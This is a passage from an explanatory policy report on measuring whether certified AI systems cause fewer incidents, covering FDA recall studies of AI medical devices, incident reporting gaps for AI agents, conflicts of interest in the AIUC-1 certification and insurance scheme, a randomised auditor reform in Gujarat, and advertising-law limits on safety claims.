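The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Makers usually have to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, not that the new one improves patients' health. Some also test their devices in clinical studies, so researchers can check whether those devices later have fewer problems than the others.

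*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% range 1.6 to 4.7) for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. About 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance.

A newer study found a similar gap before adjustment. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024:

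| Clinical study of the device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Most of this gap disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, and the ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. Devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a clinical study, but the 95% range of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference. Ren and colleagues still list missing information as a risk factor because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher.

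The gap is probably smaller partly because Ren and colleagues adjusted for whether a device includes hardware, and Lee and colleagues did not. Of the devices that combine software with physical equipment, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of those that are software alone. Equipment can overheat or break for reasons unrelated to AI. The newer study's statistical method is also designed to pull weak estimates towards no effect, so the true gap could be larger than its estimate.

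Clinically tested devices were recalled less often, but it is unclear how much of the difference the testing caused. Makers that pay for clinical studies may also write better software and clearer instructions.

Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because someone first has to find the fault and the maker usually decides whether to act. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the study by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The study suggests that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Alternatively, their devices may be more widely used, so more people have a chance to notice a fault.

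### Reports without a denominator

Makers and hospitals also have to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 of these reports, filed from 2010 to 2023, for a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five of the devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Most reports concerned a laboratory system that identifies microbes or an app-based blood glucose monitor.

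These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the products' makers may report more diligently, and that nobody can compare the safety of devices without knowing how often people use each one.

The reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 32% lack its date. Two were classified as deaths, but neither report's text attributes the death to the device. The categories also suit broken equipment better than AI. If a model trained on one population misses more tumours in another, each missed tumour may look like an ordinary diagnostic error, and individual doctors may see too few cases to notice the pattern.

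A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 826 of the 903 devices appeared neither in the FDA's reports nor in safety notices from 18 European countries. These 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

### No unapproved group for comparison

The car studies compare AI with human drivers, and the device studies compare some approved devices with others. None of these studies measures what official approval achieves, because every product in them was on the market legally. Nobody has crash records for robotaxis that carried passengers without meeting the legal requirements, or recall records for devices the FDA kept off the market.

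Waymo's 82% therefore doesn't estimate how many injury crashes regulation prevents. If California abolished its permits for driverless cars and Waymo changed nothing about its cars, the figure would stay the same. Approval could still prevent a great deal of harm by keeping bad products off the market or making companies test more before launch. Researchers would have to look for these effects in other ways, such as comparing places that introduce a requirement at different times.

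Approval also means less for cars than for medical devices. Under federal law, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service with it in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into the data behind the certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The government is still planning to ask for comments on how to test automated driving and track its safety, according to the regulatory agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website.

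However, the comparison with people helps in deciding whether an AI system should do their work, and certification statistics are little use for that decision. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis needs to know whether they injure fewer people than the drivers they replace. A bank considering an AI agent likewise needs to compare the agent with its own staff.

### What AI agents and chatbots lack

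| | Driverless cars | Medical AI | AI agents and chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A collision, usually recorded by sensors | An injury, malfunction or recall | No agreed definition |
| Duty to report | Yes, for specified crashes | Yes, for specified events | None for most operators |
| Exposure | Miles, which Waymo publishes voluntarily | Unknown | Conversations, which operators can count but rarely publish |
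| Human benchmark | Police records | None in these studies | Almost none |
| Group without approval | None | None | Uncertified agents |

For AI agents, the hardest problem with outcome data is that incidents are missing from it. A robotaxi's sensors register a collision, and the other driver usually notices it too. If an agent gives someone the wrong refund deadline, its logs may contain every word of the conversation, but they do not show that the deadline was wrong. General databases of AI incidents cannot fill this gap because they depend mainly on news reports.

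Exposure should be much easier to measure for AI agents than for medical devices, because operators already have the logs. A company could also create a human benchmark by having the same reviewers score random samples of conversations handled by its staff and by its AI agent, without telling them which is which. The two samples would need to contain similar requests, just as Waymo has to compare its cars with people driving on similar streets. If staff handle only the complaints that the agent could not resolve, their error rate will look too high.

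Researchers can compare certified AI agents with uncertified ones, because certification is voluntary and many agents operate without it. Self-selection makes the comparison imperfect, but driverless cars and medical devices have no uncertified group at all. Compulsory certification would remove this comparison group for AI agents too.

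## Who should collect and publish the figures

Comparing certified AI agents with uncertified ones requires records on both groups, and no single organisation is likely to have all of them. A certifier, an insurer and a regulator would each see part of what happens, and each may benefit if the reported incident figure for certified agents is low.

| | Certifier | Insurer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
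| Sees | Who applied, passed, failed or let a certificate lapse, and when; test results; complaints | Policies, how long each was in force, and claims, for certified and uncertified clients | Whatever the law makes operators report, from both groups |
| Misses | Nearly everything about uncertified agents; incidents that clients hide | Uninsured operators; small losses; harm to people who never demand compensation | Incidents that nobody noticed or that fall below the legal threshold; often exposure |
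| Gains from a low number | More applicants | More customers, but it loses money if it believes a number that is too low | Credit for a scheme it runs or promotes |

The insurer has the best reason to find out the true incident rate, because a wrong rate leads to wrong premiums. It has much less reason to publish that rate, since doing so would help its competitors. It could also set prices from an accurate internal figure and advertise a more flattering one.

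Only a regulator can compel reports from operators that have no contract with a certifier or an insurer. But a government that promotes a scheme is not a neutral source. The British government has repeatedly cited the 92% figure for Cyber Essentials, apparently without publishing the number of policies or claims behind it.

It would be better for certifiers to supply a dated list of applications and certificates, for insurers to supply policies and losses, and for an organisation that sells neither certificates nor insurance to link the two and publish the results. This could be a regulator, a statistics office or a university, as long as the certifier cannot block publication. Linking the records requires each deployment to have an identifier that appears on both its certificate and its insurance policy, which is easy to arrange when a scheme starts but hard to add later.

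### The dispute over AIUC

AIUC combines several of these roles. It writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the outside auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents.

The company seeking certification chooses its auditor, and auditing firms compete for repeat business. Schellman, one such firm, says it does not advise the companies it audits. That removes one conflict of interest, but a strict auditor can still lose a client to a lenient one.

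The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that AIUC's combination of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step, as *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports. The article compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder and chief executive, responded to this comparison in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, whose host has invested in the company. He said that rating agencies had no direct financial stake in whether their ratings were right, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". He cited as a precedent the UL mark on electrical products, which began with insurers that wanted fewer fires.

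According to co-founder Rajiv Dattani, AIUC's stake would come from its plan to become a managing general agent, which designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would pay the claims, but AIUC's income from them would depend on their profit, so it would earn little or nothing after large losses. Kvist added that insurers would also stop working with it. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, names Beazley as one of these insurers.

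The founders' reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much AIUC earns from certification and how much from insurance. Kvist confirmed that certification costs roughly five to six figures in dollars a year. Suppose a certifier charges $50,000 per agent and earns $2 million a year in insurance commission, and that it would lose the whole commission in a year with a large claim. If passing a weak agent raises the chance of such a claim by 1 percentage point, the certifier loses $20,000 on average, which is less than the fee, so it gains by passing the agent. If the chance rises by 5 points, the expected loss is $100,000, and the certifier does better to refuse the agent.

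AIUC's financial stake also covers only some failures. AIUC loses no commission when a certified agent without its insurance causes harm. Dattani said many losses from AI are in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and that insurers might not even see them. A certifier can also collect fees for years before a rare disaster costs it anything. And insurance may give AIUC a good reason to audit strictly, but not to publish an unflattering incident rate.

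### What evidence would settle it

An independent team could retest a random sample of certified agents without warning, soon after AIUC's own tests, and count how many should have failed. If there were very few, Korman could still be right about the conflicts, but they would have done little damage so far. If there were many, the founders' reply would have failed in practice.

The team should also compare the certified agents that AIUC insures with those it doesn't. If the founders are right about incentives, wrongful passes should be rarer among the insured agents. Operators of riskier agents may be more eager to buy insurance, so the comparison would have to adjust for what the agents do.

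AIUC could provide other evidence itself:

- the share of its income that depends on insurance losses
- the share of certified agents that it insures
- the share of applicants that fail, for each auditor
- how often companies change auditors after a bad result

Insurance discounts for certified agents would also be informative. Kvist told Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, that agents passing the audit could get better terms. If AIUC's partner insurers, which pay the claims, offer a large discount and keep it after several years of losses, they presumably find the certificate useful. That would support the predictive claim but not the causal one.

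AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, discloses the company's commercial interest in third-party assurance, but its statement of interest does not mention insurance. The response also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should not choose their own safety auditors, and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on the assessment. Another option is to keep the auditors but change who chooses and pays them, which researchers have tested in a large experiment on industrial pollution.

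In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The rules included safeguards, such as a three-year limit on auditing the same factory and the threat of losing accreditation. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while doing the work properly cost up to about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

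Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 factories over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
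4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the factories that still chose their own auditors. The auditors there had reported 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The table compares the two systems:

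| | Factory chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limits | 29% | 5% |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the reformed system cannot explain the drop.

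The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

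Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But paying for accuracy requires repeat measurements, and repeat measurements alone might do little if a factory could still replace a strict auditor.

An AI certifier could adopt the whole arrangement. Operators would pay into a common fund, an outside body would assign auditors at random, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the agent. AIUC already runs the technical tests itself, so an operator cannot choose a lenient tester. However, the operator still pays AIUC and chooses the auditor that examines its documents and controls.

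The effect on AI operators could be smaller than in Gujarat, where the regulator could cut off a factory's water and electricity. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about one factory in ten. An AI operator can leave a voluntary scheme it finds too strict. Auditing an AI agent also involves more judgement than measuring smoke, so two honest auditors will disagree more often, and an accuracy bonus would have to allow for that.

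Better detection made the reformed factories look worse, as it did the hospitals that scanned more patients for blood clots. Over the two years, auditors reported more pollution at the reformed factories than at the others, although independent measurements later found less. If an AI certifier makes its checks more honest, its published figures may also get worse at first, and buyers should not punish it for that.

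### What a published claim should contain

Anyone who publishes a claim that certified AI systems have fewer incidents should provide at least the following:

1. The definition of an incident, including the threshold for "serious", with proof that the publisher fixed it before collecting the data.
2. The number of incidents and the number of deployments in each group, not only a percentage.
3. The exposure in each group, in a unit that suits the type of incident, and the dates it covers.
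4. Every certificate ever issued, with the dates on which it began, lapsed or was withdrawn, and the number of applicants that failed.
5. The version of the standard that each deployment met, and the model it was running at the time of any incident.
6. How each incident came to light, such as a customer's complaint, a review of transcripts, an insurance claim or a news report, and whether the publisher searched equally hard in both groups.
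7. How the publisher chose the comparison group, and how its members differ from the certified deployments in size, industry and use.
8. Access for outside analysts to the records behind the totals, with names removed where necessary.

Research that uses certifiers' records needs planning, because certifiers usually promise their clients confidentiality. A new certification scheme can require applicants to consent to such research. The certifier may check an analyst's report for trade secrets, but it should not be able to block publication of the results.

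AIUC has proposed several of these items for banks and other financial institutions. In its submission, it recommends recording how an incident was detected, how long that took, which configuration it affected and which control limited the loss. It also wants assurance records to name the version of the criteria. AIUC could publish the same information about the agents it certifies.

In the submission, AIUC proposes a definition of an AI incident that includes unauthorised actions and "material control failure", even if nobody suffers harm. This definition is useful for learning from mistakes, but it would produce a much higher count than one limited to harmful events.

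A complete list of certificates will probably have to come from the certifier. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, now lets companies that hold an AIUC-1 certificate add a mark to their entries in its public security registry. This helps a buyer check one supplier, but companies outside the registry won't appear, and those in it can leave the mark off.

### Separate results for each version of the standard

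AIUC updates its standard every quarter, so a single incident rate for its certified agents would combine several versions of the standard. According to Mindgard, the January 2026 revision alone changed dozens of requirements and added a large set of controls for voice agents.

Suppose agents certified under an old version of the standard had 4 incidents in 400 deployment-years (1% a year), and agents certified under a new version had 3 in 100 (3% a year). If only the combined rate of 1.4% were published, a buyer considering an agent certified under the new version would see a figure based mostly on agents certified under the old one, and would not learn that the newer group has had a higher incident rate so far. The new version may not be the cause, since it may have attracted operators whose agents do riskier work.

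Three incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, because the 95% range for the newer group runs from about 0.6% to 8.8%. The certifier can address this by publishing a row for each version and adding up the rows for versions between which the relevant requirements did not change. For example, if a revision affects only voice agents, the certifier can combine results for text agents from before and after the revision. The certifier should decide which versions to combine before it sees the incident counts.

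Each deployment's time should count towards the version it had most recently passed, as with certificates issued partway through a year. The comparison group should cover the same months.

### What each kind of evidence allows a certifier to say

The four readings of "fewer incidents" need different evidence, so they also need different wording. The figures in the last column are invented:

| Reading | Evidence it needs | Wording that the evidence permits |
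|---|---|---|
| Descriptive: people recorded fewer incidents | The eight items above | "Last year we recorded serious incidents at 5 of 500 certified agents and 150 of 5,000 uncertified ones. The certified agents held half as many conversations each." |
| Predictive: expect fewer next year | The same gap in new data, after adjusting for exposure and detection, with a similar mix of operators and systems | "Certified agents had fewer incidents per conversation in each of the past three years. We expect this to continue if similar operators apply." |
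| Causal: certification prevents incidents | A lottery for start dates, or another design that separates certification from how careful operators already were | "In a randomised trial, certification reduced false refund promises by 20% (95% range 8% to 31%)." |
| Absolute: certified systems are safe | Upper limits on the rate of every serious harm, including rare ones, set against what is acceptable for a particular use | Never simply "safe". At most: "We checked 300 million conversations for leaks of card numbers and found none." |

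The wording for the causal claim covers only the kind of incident the trial measured. Even AIUC writes that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

### What advertising law requires

In the United States, the FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. Under its 1984 policy statement on substantiation, a company that advertises a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests prove", must have at least that level of proof. For safety claims, the FTC generally expects competent and reliable scientific evidence, which means research that qualified people conducted objectively using accepted methods.

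The FTC has applied these rules to AI products. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text. Competitors can also sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, but they usually have to prove that the claim is false or misleading, not just poorly supported.

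In the United Kingdom, the Advertising Standards Authority enforces a code that requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. A comparison with "uncertified agents" in general will often identify no competitor, and under the code's rule for such comparisons, advertisers must not choose elements of the comparison that give them an unrepresentative advantage. The code also protects business customers, but it excludes press releases, so it probably did not cover the British government's 2026 press release about Cyber Essentials.

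British and EU rules are stricter when an advert identifies a competitor. The advert must objectively compare features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2006 that if an advert leaves out the details of a comparison, the advertiser must tell people where they can easily find them. Under the EU directive on comparative advertising, courts can require the advertiser to prove its factual claims, and can treat a claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or insufficient.

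American and European regulators consider how customers are likely to understand an advert, as well as whether it is literally true. The certifier in the invented example could therefore get into trouble for advertising "67% fewer incidents", even though the arithmetic is right. The slogan ignores exposure, and many customers would take it to mean that certification prevents incidents. To use it safely, the certifier would need evidence for that causal claim.
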